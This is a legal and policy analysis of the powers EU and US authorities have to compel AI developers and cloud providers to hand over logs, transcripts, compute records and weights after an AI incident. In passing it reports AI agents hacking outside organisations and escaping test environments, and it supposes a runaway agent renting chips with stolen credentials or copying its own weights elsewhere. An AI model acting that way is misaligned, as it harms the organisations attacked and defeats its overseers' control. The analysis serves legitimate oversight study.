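Under Article 2(3), the Commission can have the provider disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that could see the examiners' prompts would learn what they suspected and might prepare an explanation. But disabling the logs also removes an independent record of what the examiners did. If someone later alleged that the examiners had altered a file or leaked the weights, both the provider and the Commission would have less evidence of whether that was true.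 The articles on evaluations don't require the Commission to keep a substitute log. After an incident, engineers would also have to turn off logging of the Commission's access without turning off logging that might capture an attack still in progress.

Article 14(4) covers information that a provider shares in real time or near real time through an API or similar means. The Commission defines the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to suggest another method. Such a feed could help show whether the attack on the benefits system is still going on, which stored records can't. But the paragraph only regulates how the sharing works, so the duty to share has to come from a request or decision under the Act.

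### Who would carry out the evaluation

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Article 4 of the implementing regulation allows it to build a standing list of experts through an open call, and then choose from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure, which is poorly suited to an emergency. The standing list could save a lot of time, but only if the Commission has filled it before the incident.

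Article 3 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also assess the expert's information security before the appointment. The people who know frontier models best often work with the companies that build them, so these checks may exclude some of the most capable candidates or complicate their appointment. However, a past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

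A provider may object to an expert in writing, but the objection doesn't suspend the evaluation. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert fails the criteria.

Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He wrote in May 2026, before the powers took effect, so he was predicting the Office's capacity rather than reporting on its performance.

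Under the July amendments, the Office is to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the annual budget. The amendments also add to its work by making it the sole supervisor of many AI systems. An emergency evaluation would need people who can set up a secure connection at night, rerun an agent and interpret what it does. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation provides for an on-call team.

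### A decision served on a Friday evening

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a minimum period for granting access, so the Commission could in principle set a limit of 24 hours. Article 13 requires it to take account of the facts, the law and the interests involved when setting a limit, in particular the right to be heard and the need for an efficient investigation. An ongoing attack would support a short limit, as long as the provider could meet the demand in that time.

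Under Article 12(2), periods begin on the working day after the event that triggers them, so a provider given 24 hours may have longer. Suppose the Commission serves a decision at 18:00 on a Friday and gives the provider 24 hours to grant access. If service is the triggering event, and Saturday and Sunday are not working days, the period begins on Monday. Counted from the first hour of Monday, it ends at the end of that day, 78 hours after service. If Monday were a public holiday, the provider would have 102 hours. If the decision were served at 18:00 on a Tuesday, the provider would have until the end of Wednesday, or 30 hours.

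This reading of the text is not settled, and the Commission would have two answers to it. Article 12(2) applies to events named in the Act or the implementing regulation, and neither names the event that starts the time for access. The Commission might therefore fix an hour, such as 18:00 on Saturday, leaving no period to calculate. The provider could respond that this makes Article 12 meaningless. The Commission could also rely on the separate duty to give access "without undue delay". A developer able to open an API connection on Friday night would arguably breach that duty by waiting until Monday, even if the formal limit had not expired.

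The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons and applies before the time limit expires. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are sufficient and whether an extension could harm the investigation, and it can refuse. The request doesn't suspend the time limit. In the Friday example, a provider that asked on Monday afternoon would have had almost three days to prepare its case.

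According to Springlex, an online copy of the Act, model providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, which contains general rules on product regulation. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority imposes a measure or order, unless the matter is urgent on health, safety or other public-interest grounds. It is uncertain how far this applies to an access decision. In an emergency, the Commission would be wise to explain in its decision why it could not wait.

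Fining a provider takes much longer. The Commission must first send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. The difference is reasonable, because a company may need more time to defend itself against a large fine than to open a connection to its model. But a provider that misses a 24-hour limit may not face any financial consequence until long afterwards.

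### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The most serious dispute is whether these powers apply to incidents during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Lawyers argue that testing falls outside the Act because of its research exemption.

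Their argument has a clear basis in the text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

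The opposing argument is that once an agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a company that serves European customers, the experiment has the kind of effect on the EU market that the Act exists to prevent. The definition of systemic risk given in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* refers to a significant impact on the Union market and to actual or foreseeable harm to public security. An agent attacking real servers is also arguably operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended.

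The lawyers' reading is better for a model that nobody has released. Market impact appears in the definition of a risk, not in the rules on which models the Act covers. The Act describes making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent's escape is not such a supply. The exception for real-world testing also seems to apply to tests a company plans, not to accidents.

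However, the exemption no longer applies once the provider has placed the model on the market, so a developer has a much weaker case for exemption when it tests a released model internally. The Hugging Face hack involved several models, and the exemption could cover some of them but not others. If a developer later releases its prototype, the model comes within the definition from then on, and what happened in testing becomes relevant to whether the developer assessed the model's risks properly.

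The Commission can also ask about a company's practices instead of a particular prototype. Constantin reports that its requests to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company that uses the same test environment for released and unreleased models would struggle to argue that the question is unrelated to the released ones. Such a request is therefore easier to defend legally than a decision demanding a prototype's weights. But it may be less useful to the judge in the benefits case, because answers about general security practice won't show what one agent did on one night.

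Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act. Under the EU treaties, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so a provider that disputed the scope of the Act would still have to give access or risk a fine while the case was pending.

### Corrective and interim measures

The European Commission's *Article 93* covers the actions the Commission can require of a provider, rather than disclosure. The Commission may require the provider to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation in Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also require mitigation if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A structured dialogue beforehand is again optional. According to Christoph, if the provider offers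 commitments during the dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The power to require compliance doesn't cover the reporting duty in Article 55, though a provider could still be fined for failing to report an incident. Mitigation measures, such as better logs of what agents do, might improve future evidence, but the Commission could order them only after an evaluation.

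Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. The regulation gives the example of a measure that keeps a model off the market.

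That example is not the only permitted measure, so the Commission could try to order a provider to suspend the deletion of its logs. Article 91 doesn't provide for such a preservation order. The provider could object that interim measures exist to prevent serious damage and that keeping records prevents none. It could also argue that an implementing regulation may only add detail to powers in the Act, and that the Act doesn't mention interim measures for models. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine. A preservation order would be a sensible first step in the benefits emergency, but its legal basis is weak.

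### Can officials enter the premises?

The AI Office's powers over models don't allow it to enter a building, question staff there or seize equipment. The July 2026 amendments allow it to enter buildings and question staff, but not seize equipment, when it inspects certain AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 75* defines these systems, which include those developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. There are exceptions, such as certain systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The Office also oversees systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

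| Power | Over models (Articles 91 to 93) | Over these AI systems (Articles 75a to 75c) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding information request | Yes | Yes, if the Office issues it as a decision |
| Access order | Yes | Yes |
| Order to retain data and documents | No express power | Yes |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, to the company's business premises in the EU |
| Questions to staff on site | No | Yes |
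| Daily penalties for refusal | No express power | Yes, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover |

During an inspection, officials may examine and copy data on any medium, seal rooms and records, and ask staff for explanations. Before an inspection, the Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the member state where the company or its representative is located. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can apply for permission in advance in case the company refuses entry, much as competition inspectors do.

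An agent that a developer builds on its own model could count as one of these systems. The Office might then investigate the same incident through the agent and obtain the retention order and inspection that it couldn't get through the model. One limit is that the premises must be in the EU and belong to the company under inspection, so officials can't enter a laboratory in San Francisco or, under this power, an unrelated cloud provider's data centre.

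The Office can also enforce only duties that already apply to the system. The main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, it would have to rely mostly on the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, and an agent that hacks a government portal doesn't obviously breach either. Article 75a also limits use of the information collected to the purposes of the AI Act. On a strict reading, the Office could not hand over its copies of transcripts to help a national judge decide whether ministers should have emergency powers.

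### What happens if a provider refuses

A provider that refuses information or access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the ceiling for companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The official text applies the same 3 per cent to refusals as to other infringements, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusals, 1 per cent or €7.5 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

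A fine this large gives a company good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't itself give the Commission access to the model. Suppose the provider in the Friday example is still refusing when its time limit expires on Monday night. If the Commission sends preliminary findings on Tuesday, the 21 days begin on Wednesday and end on the Tuesday three weeks later. Unless the provider answers early, the Commission cannot adopt a fine until 26 days after it served the access decision. In practice it would take longer, because the provider is also entitled to see the Commission's file, and disputes over business secrets in that file have their own one-week periods.

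Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose fines, but not daily penalties. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to calculate the amount, and the implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on limitation periods, but neither creates the power. Daily penalties would put more pressure on a provider during the emergency, because each further day of refusal would add to the amount it owes. The Commission can count the duration of a refusal when it sets the fine, so delay can increase it, but the provider doesn't know by how much while it is deciding whether to comply.

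The threat of losing the European market may work faster. The Commission could ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model under Article 93, or order an interim measure if it had prima facie evidence of an infringement. This would matter very little to a company whose prototype was never for sale, but a great deal to one with many European customers. Neither step would produce the transcript, and if a developer is willing to accept the fine and the loss of the market, the Commission has no power under Articles 91 to 93 to take the evidence by force.

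## What can American authorities compel under general law?

American investigators who want evidence from an AI developer mostly have to use powers that legislators wrote for fraud, crime and defence supply. One of these, the search warrant, is stronger than anything the AI Office can use over models, because it lets officers enter a building and take the evidence. But a warrant requires grounds to suspect a crime. Demands that don't require such grounds usually give the company weeks to answer, and objections can add months.

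### Civil demands from the FTC and state attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and its main tool for gathering evidence is the civil investigative demand. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, the FTC can issue one only if it has reason to believe that the recipient may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. The recipient doesn't have to be a suspect, so a cloud provider can receive a demand as well as a developer. The statute's definition of documents includes logs and electronic files, which covers transcripts and arguably weights. The FTC can also require written answers and testimony.

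An FTC commissioner must sign each demand under a resolution of the whole Commission. In November 2023 the Commission adopted a ten-year resolution for products and services that use AI, so no new vote is needed if that resolution is still in force. The subject matter of the investigation is a bigger obstacle. An AI agent's break-in at a government department doesn't by itself deceive or injure consumers, so the FTC would have to connect it to something that does, such as a false promise about security.

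The return date must leave a reasonable time to assemble the material, and about 30 days is common. Service is quick because any FTC investigator may deliver the demand anywhere within the territorial jurisdiction of an American court, according to CounselStack. The recipient has 20 days from service, or until the return date if that comes first, to petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. Filing the petition pauses the deadline for the disputed parts. A very short return date therefore wouldn't help the FTC much, because even a company given six hours to comply could petition before the deadline.

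The FTC's rules give the Commission 40 days to decide on a company's petition against a demand, so the company could still be withholding the disputed logs 60 days after service. If it loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order. Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025) reproduce the papers from one such dispute, in which the Commission rejected a petition from the car dealer Leader Automotive Group and then had to petition a court to enforce the same demand. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers can issue a similar demand under a separate statute, with the same 20-day limit for objecting, but the recipient objects directly to a court.

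State attorneys general have comparable powers. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department, including the attorney general, subpoena documents and testimony on matters within the department's jurisdiction. The state's supreme court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that the inquiry must be lawful, the demand sufficiently definite and the material reasonably relevant. The attorney general enforces SB 53's penalties, and could therefore subpoena a large developer's logs to check whether it should have reported an incident. Cal OES can't issue such a subpoena itself, so in practice someone has to alert the attorney general first.

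California's Government Code sets no deadline for complying with an attorney general's subpoena, but recipients usually get a few weeks. A company that objects can withhold the documents and wait for the attorney general to petition the superior court. It risks contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business. A recipient who objects must first ask the attorney general to withdraw or change the subpoena, and can then ask a court to quash it.

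### A chair's letter and a congressional subpoena

The chair of a congressional committee can write to a company for documents at any time, and the company can decline, but knowingly making a false statement in a committee's investigation can be a crime. A subpoena is legally binding. Many House committees let the chair issue one alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, a requirement the Supreme Court interpreted broadly in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). An inquiry into whether the government needs emergency powers over data centres would easily meet that requirement.

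A company is unlikely to get a court to block a congressional subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects legislators from such suits when they act within the legislative sphere. The company can negotiate with the committee, or refuse and risk contempt. If the committee and then the full chamber vote to hold it in contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Either chamber can instead file a civil suit to enforce the subpoena, but that can take months or years.

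If the benefits system in the opening example were American, a subpoena would be the only binding demand legislators could issue without the executive's help. But they would depend on the executive to prosecute a refusal, even though they were checking the executive's own claim. Party control also matters. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Until then, members of the president's party chair them.

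### Grand jury subpoenas and search warrants

A federal grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges, and prosecutors use its subpoenas to gather evidence. The court clerk signs the form blank, and the prosecutor fills in the recipient, the material and the date. The prosecutor doesn't have to show probable cause, meaning facts that make a crime reasonably likely. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a challenge on relevance succeeds only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. The recipient can also argue that compliance would be unreasonable or oppressive. A company can't refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals.

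Subpoenas often give recipients two to four weeks to respond, but prosecutors can also issue a "forthwith" subpoena, which demands the material at once. The Justice Department's manual allows this only when an immediate response is justified and the chief federal prosecutor for the district approves. It is probably the fastest demand that doesn't require probable cause. A company can still object to a judge, and only a judge can punish a refusal.

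Grand jury evidence is secret, which limits its use in a public emergency. Prosecutors may warn officials about some attacks, but they generally can't give the transcripts to a congressional committee. As a result, the committee might still be deciding on emergency powers without knowing that the Justice Department had established by morning that no AI agent was involved.

To get a search warrant, an officer must show a judge probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place, and must describe what to seize. The company being searched need not be a suspect, as the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), a case about a search of a student newspaper. Under the federal rules, a judge can hear the application by telephone and issue the warrant the same night. Officers then have up to 14 days to carry it out, and need good cause to enter between 10 p.m.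 and 6 a.m. The company usually can't object until after the search, when it can ask the court to return its property.

Probable cause can be harder to establish when an AI agent acts without instruction. The federal computer crime statute punishes a person who intentionally gains unauthorised access, so if no person intended the break-in, there may be no offender. This rarely defeats probable cause early in an investigation, because an intrusion into a benefits system looks like a crime and officers are still trying to identify the attacker. It becomes a problem if the developer has already explained convincingly that its own agent did it by accident.

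A warrant doesn't itself require the company's engineers to decrypt the weights or find the right log store, so prosecutors have asked for separate orders under the All Writs Act of 1789. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and about six weeks after the order the FBI found another way in and dropped the request, before any appeals court had ruled.

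The table ranks the instruments by how soon an authority could expect evidence from an unwilling company. Most of the return dates reflect common practice, because statutes and court rules seldom set them.

| Instrument | Who signs | What the authority must show | Usual return date | How to contest it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Judge | Probable cause; a specific place and specific items | None; officers can search within hours | Motion afterwards, for return of property or to exclude evidence | The officers |
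| Grand jury subpoena | Court clerk, in blank; prosecutor completes it | Possible relevance to a criminal investigation | 2 to 4 weeks, or at once if "forthwith" | Motion to quash | Federal court, through contempt |
| State attorney general's subpoena | Attorney general or a delegate | Lawful inquiry and reasonable relevance | A few weeks | Objection in state court | State court |
| FTC civil investigative demand | One commissioner, under a Commission resolution | Reason to believe the recipient may hold relevant material | About 30 days | Petition to the FTC, then opposition in court | Federal court, at the FTC's request |
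| Congressional subpoena | Usually the committee chair | Legislative purpose and relevance | 1 to 3 weeks | Objection to the committee; courts rarely step in early | Prosecutors after a contempt vote, or a civil court |
| Chair's letter | Chair | Nothing | Often 2 weeks | Decline | Nobody |

A subpoena can require a company to hand over an existing file, but it doesn't require the company to keep a model running so that officials can test it. So none of these instruments does quite what the AI Office's access order does. If the logs contain customers' messages, the Stored Communications Act may limit which instrument an authority can use.

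Federal obstruction law partly makes up for the lack of a general preservation order. Destroying records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't formally begun. A company that knowingly lets its deletion schedule run after receiving a subpoena takes a serious risk. But the offence requires intent, so it doesn't cover routine deletion of logs before anyone at the company has reason to expect an inquiry.

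### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has since defined to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The section applies to any person, including a cloud provider, and sets no minimum time to respond. The president could also use the record-keeping power to order the preservation of records.

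The demand must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, to enforce or administer the Act. The section also allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. According to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, the president's rules must ensure that officials use this power only after clearly defining the purpose of the inquiry and confirming that no government agency already has adequate data. In an emergency, officials might have to call the FBI and other agencies to check for such data before issuing the demand.

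If a company ignores a subpoena under section 705, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison might persuade its executives to comply.

It is uncertain whether section 705 covers a complete copy of the weights, though transcripts and compute records do not raise this difficulty. The government could call weights information because they are data. A developer would reply that they are its main product and that a working copy lets the government use it. The original Act had a separate power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Reading section 705 to cover weights would arguably restore part of that power.

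President Biden used the section for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models, including any trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure SB 53 later adopted. Companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, wrote in late January 2024 that companies were about to start reporting.

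The order required information about the weights, not the weights themselves. It also worked slowly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly notices, after which companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Critics argued that the Act exists to secure supplies and can't support general oversight of a technology. The department relied on the power to study the industrial base, which it regularly uses for compulsory surveys of other industries.

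President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, before the proposed rule became final or any court had settled the argument. The revocation ended the AI reporting programme but left section 705 unchanged, so a president could start a similar programme without new legislation.

No comparable compulsory programme is publicly known today. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers for early access to their models through a voluntary 30-day review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since described incident reporting as a national security duty, but the Axios report on this mentioned no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Some uncertainty remains because the administration has not published its framework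 for AI models, as Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in October.

In February 2026 defence officials threatened to invoke the Act to get wider military use of Anthropic's models, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). A lawyer AP interviewed said nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The dispute concerned the supply of a product and didn't test section 705.

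The Act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026. A clause in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date from 30 September, and Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a separate bill that would renew the Act for five years. If Congress does nothing, section 705's own terms allow it to be used for two more years, but a company could object that little is left to enforce or administer once the rest of the Act has lapsed.

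### Could the government demand the weights within six hours?

Suppose the president cites section 705 and an ongoing attack on the benefits system to order a developer to deliver a complete copy of a model's weights within six hours, and threatens to prosecute its executives if they refuse. Even if section 705 covers weights, the developer could rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and on the Fifth, which requires compensation when the government takes property.

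**Reasonableness.** In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a federal official could subpoena newspaper companies' records to check their compliance with wage law without first having grounds to suspect a violation. An agency may demand records if Congress has authorised the inquiry, the records are relevant, and the demand is neither too vague nor broader than the inquiry requires.

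The government would argue that its demand is unusually precise because it asks for one set of files that the developer can easily identify, whereas a typical subpoena requires a search through years of correspondence. With its own copy, the government could rerun the attack without trusting the developer's machines or staff. The developer would reply that the weights contain no record of the attack but do contain all the model's other capabilities, including any ability to hack or to help design weapons. It would add that transcripts and supervised tests on its own premises would answer the government's question at far less risk.

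The developer has the better argument as long as it offers those alternatives. A judge would probably accept that the weights are relevant and order supervised access to them. The case for ordering a copy is much stronger if the developer refuses supervision, or if investigators have evidence that it showed them a different model.

**Review before compliance.** A business must have a chance to put its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing to show its records. The Supreme Court held this by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), striking down a Los Angeles law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. An operator who refused could be jailed for six months. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court noted that it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and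 running a car junkyard.

The president's order offers no such review, so it would probably fail. The government could fix this by naming a judge to hear objections before 18:00 and suspending penalties until the judge rules. *Patel* sets no minimum length for the review, and the Court expected simple hearings. The developer would answer that six hours might be enough to argue about a hotel register but not about the security of files worth billions of dollars, especially if the judge needs a technical expert. It could add that federal law hardly regulates AI, so making it a fifth closely regulated industry would be premature.

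*Patel* suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The Court said that if an officer reasonably suspects a hotel operator will tamper with the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing. An order could likewise freeze the logs and checkpoints immediately while the judge considers who may see them. A court is much more likely to accept a six-hour deadline for preservation than for delivery of the weights.

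Under the **exigent circumstances** exception, officers can search without a warrant when they have a compelling need to act and no time to get one, for example to save a life or stop someone from destroying evidence. A court reviews the search afterwards. If an AI agent is disabling hospitals and only the developer's systems can show how to stop it, the government has a serious argument for entering at once.

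The argument is weaker for a copy of the weights. A checkpoint remains available unless someone deletes it, and officers could guard the servers while they apply for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed police to keep a man out of his home for about two hours while a colleague obtained a warrant. If a judge can be reached by telephone, it is hard to claim that six hours was too little time. The emergency also limits what officers can do without a warrant. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), the Court rejected a four-day warrantless search of an apartment where a police officer had been shot, because the emergency had ended long before the search did. By the same reasoning, the government could hardly justify keeping a copy of the weights after the attack had stopped.

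Exigency is also a defence for officers who search without a warrant. It doesn't require the developer's engineers to package and send the files, so the president would still need section 705 or another statute to compel them to do so.

**Trade secrets as property.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property that the government can take only with compensation. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The outcome depended on what the company had reason to expect. Disclosure could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted later, because Monsanto knew the new terms and sent the data anyway to get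 its products registered.

A developer would say that weights are the clearest example of such a secret, because their value depends on rivals not having them and a single leak would destroy it. Unlike Monsanto after 1978, the developer isn't applying for a licence and receives nothing in return for the files. The government would answer that giving a secret to officials who keep it confidential doesn't destroy its value. Section 705 also restricts publication. According to FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, an official who wilfully discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The president may allow disclosure, however, if secrecy would harm national defence.

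*Monsanto* is unlikely to stop the order, because the Court held that an owner who can sue for compensation later usually can't block the taking in advance. The developer might therefore have to deliver the weights and claim compensation years afterwards. If the government leaked the weights, it could owe an enormous sum, which gives officials their own reason to prefer testing the model where it already is.

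## What can be demanded from cloud providers, and across borders?

Most AI developers rent at least part of their computing capacity, and so do many of the businesses that build agents on their models. The cloud provider keeps its own records of this use for billing, maintenance and security, and an authority can check a developer's account of an incident against these records. The provider may not be entirely neutral, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers that use their data centres.

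### What a cloud provider can see

Compute records link each job to an account, a set of chips and a span of time. The cloud provider also knows, without opening the customer's files, how the customer paid and which network addresses they logged in from. Its meters record how much power the machines drew, and its network equipment records how much data moved between them and to outside networks.

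None of this normally shows what a job was for, because customers run their own software on the rented machines and often encrypt their files. Some also use confidential computing, a hardware feature that encrypts data in memory so that even the provider's staff can't read it.

Patterns of use give some clues about whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with high power use and heavy traffic between the chips. A model that answers users exchanges small amounts of data with many outside addresses, and its load rises and falls with demand. But a weather simulation can look much like training, and a customer can vary the load to disguise its work.

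Compute records are most useful for refuting very large claims. Suppose ministers say that a runaway agent rented 1,000 chips with stolen credentials and trained a frontier model over a weekend. If each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second, 1,000 chips can perform about 1.7 × 10^23 operations in 48 hours. That is less than one five-hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 begins to apply, so an investigator could refute the claim as stated with only the chip allocation and the job times. These records wouldn't prove that the agent trained nothing, because adapting an existing model takes far less computation. The agent could also have rented chips from several providers, each of which would have records of only its own share.

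A claim that a model has copied itself to another data centre is harder to test. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 minutes. If the machines holding the weights sent out only a few gigabytes in total during the period, they almost certainly didn't send a full copy. A transfer of about a terabyte would support the claim, but a routine backup looks the same. Investigators would then have to find the destination and check whether the model was running there, which could mean serving a second order on another company in another country.

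### The Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), restricts what customer data a cloud provider may give the government. The Act covers electronic communication services, such as email, and remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public. Renting out cloud capacity counts as a remote computing service, but a data centre that a developer runs only for itself falls outside both categories.

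The quickest tool in the Act is the preservation request. When a government agency asks, the provider must keep the records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval, but it receives nothing until it follows up with a court order or other legal process. The Act counts state agencies as government agencies, so Cal OES could probably send such a request to a cloud provider, even though SB 53 gives it no power over a developer's logs. A prosecutor or another authority would then have to obtain the evidence.

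What an authority needs for disclosure depends on the type of data:

- A subpoena is enough for basic account details: the customer's name and address, means of payment, session times and durations, network addresses and the types of service used.
- Other records about a customer require a court order or a warrant. For the order, the agency must give "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This is a lower standard than probable cause.
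- Contents, meaning the customer's messages and files, generally require a warrant.

The Act's text still allows an agency to obtain some contents with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and large providers now generally insist on one for any customer content. The subpoena route would also be slow. An agency can make the provider create a backup copy within two business days, but the provider cannot hand it over until at least 14 days after the customer is notified, so that the customer can object.

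Under these rules, the FTC and other civil agencies can get little from a cloud provider. They can't obtain search warrants, and the Act's court order requires a criminal investigation, so a civil demand will usually produce only basic account details. An agency that wants an AI agent's transcripts has to demand them from the cloud provider's customer, which is often the developer it wants to check on.

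### Do weights and job records fall within the Act?

Job records are records about a customer, so a prosecutor who wants all of them should get a court order. A subpoena may be enough for some of them, on the plausible but uncertain reading that the start and end of a job are session times and the kind of chip rented is a type of service.

The Act, which Congress wrote with early email and data processing in mind, applies less clearly to weights. It protects the contents of communications that a remote computing service maintains for a customer, including material created by processing what the customer sent. Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to cover most transfers of data, so these contents plausibly include weights that a developer uploads to the cloud and checkpoints that it trains there from uploaded data. The counterargument is that weights are a product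 rather than a communication. Prosecutors can avoid the dispute by getting a warrant, which satisfies the Act on either reading.

The Act can also apply to a developer that serves the public. Customers' prompts and the model's answers are probably "contents" under the Act, although courts have had little chance to rule on this. But transcripts of an internal agent involve no outside customer, so the Act wouldn't stop a developer in OpenAI's position from giving the government the logs of its own agents.

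### Voluntary disclosure in an emergency

A provider may give an American agency contents or records without any order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This can be faster than going to a judge, but the provider can refuse.

An agent that disables hospital equipment would meet the test. It is less clear whether the attack on the benefits system would, because the immediate harm is to payments. The provider would need reason to think that people could be physically harmed, perhaps because they depend on those payments for medicine or heating. A cautious lawyer might decline on the first night and wait for a warrant.

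Two other exceptions could help. A cloud provider may disclose data when necessary to protect its own rights or property, which would cover an agent's attack on the provider itself. It may also give records, but not contents, to anyone other than a government agency. Under this Act, the provider could therefore give an account's job records to the hacked company, which could pass them to investigators. The provider's contract with the customer or a privacy law might still forbid this disclosure.

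### The e-Evidence Regulation

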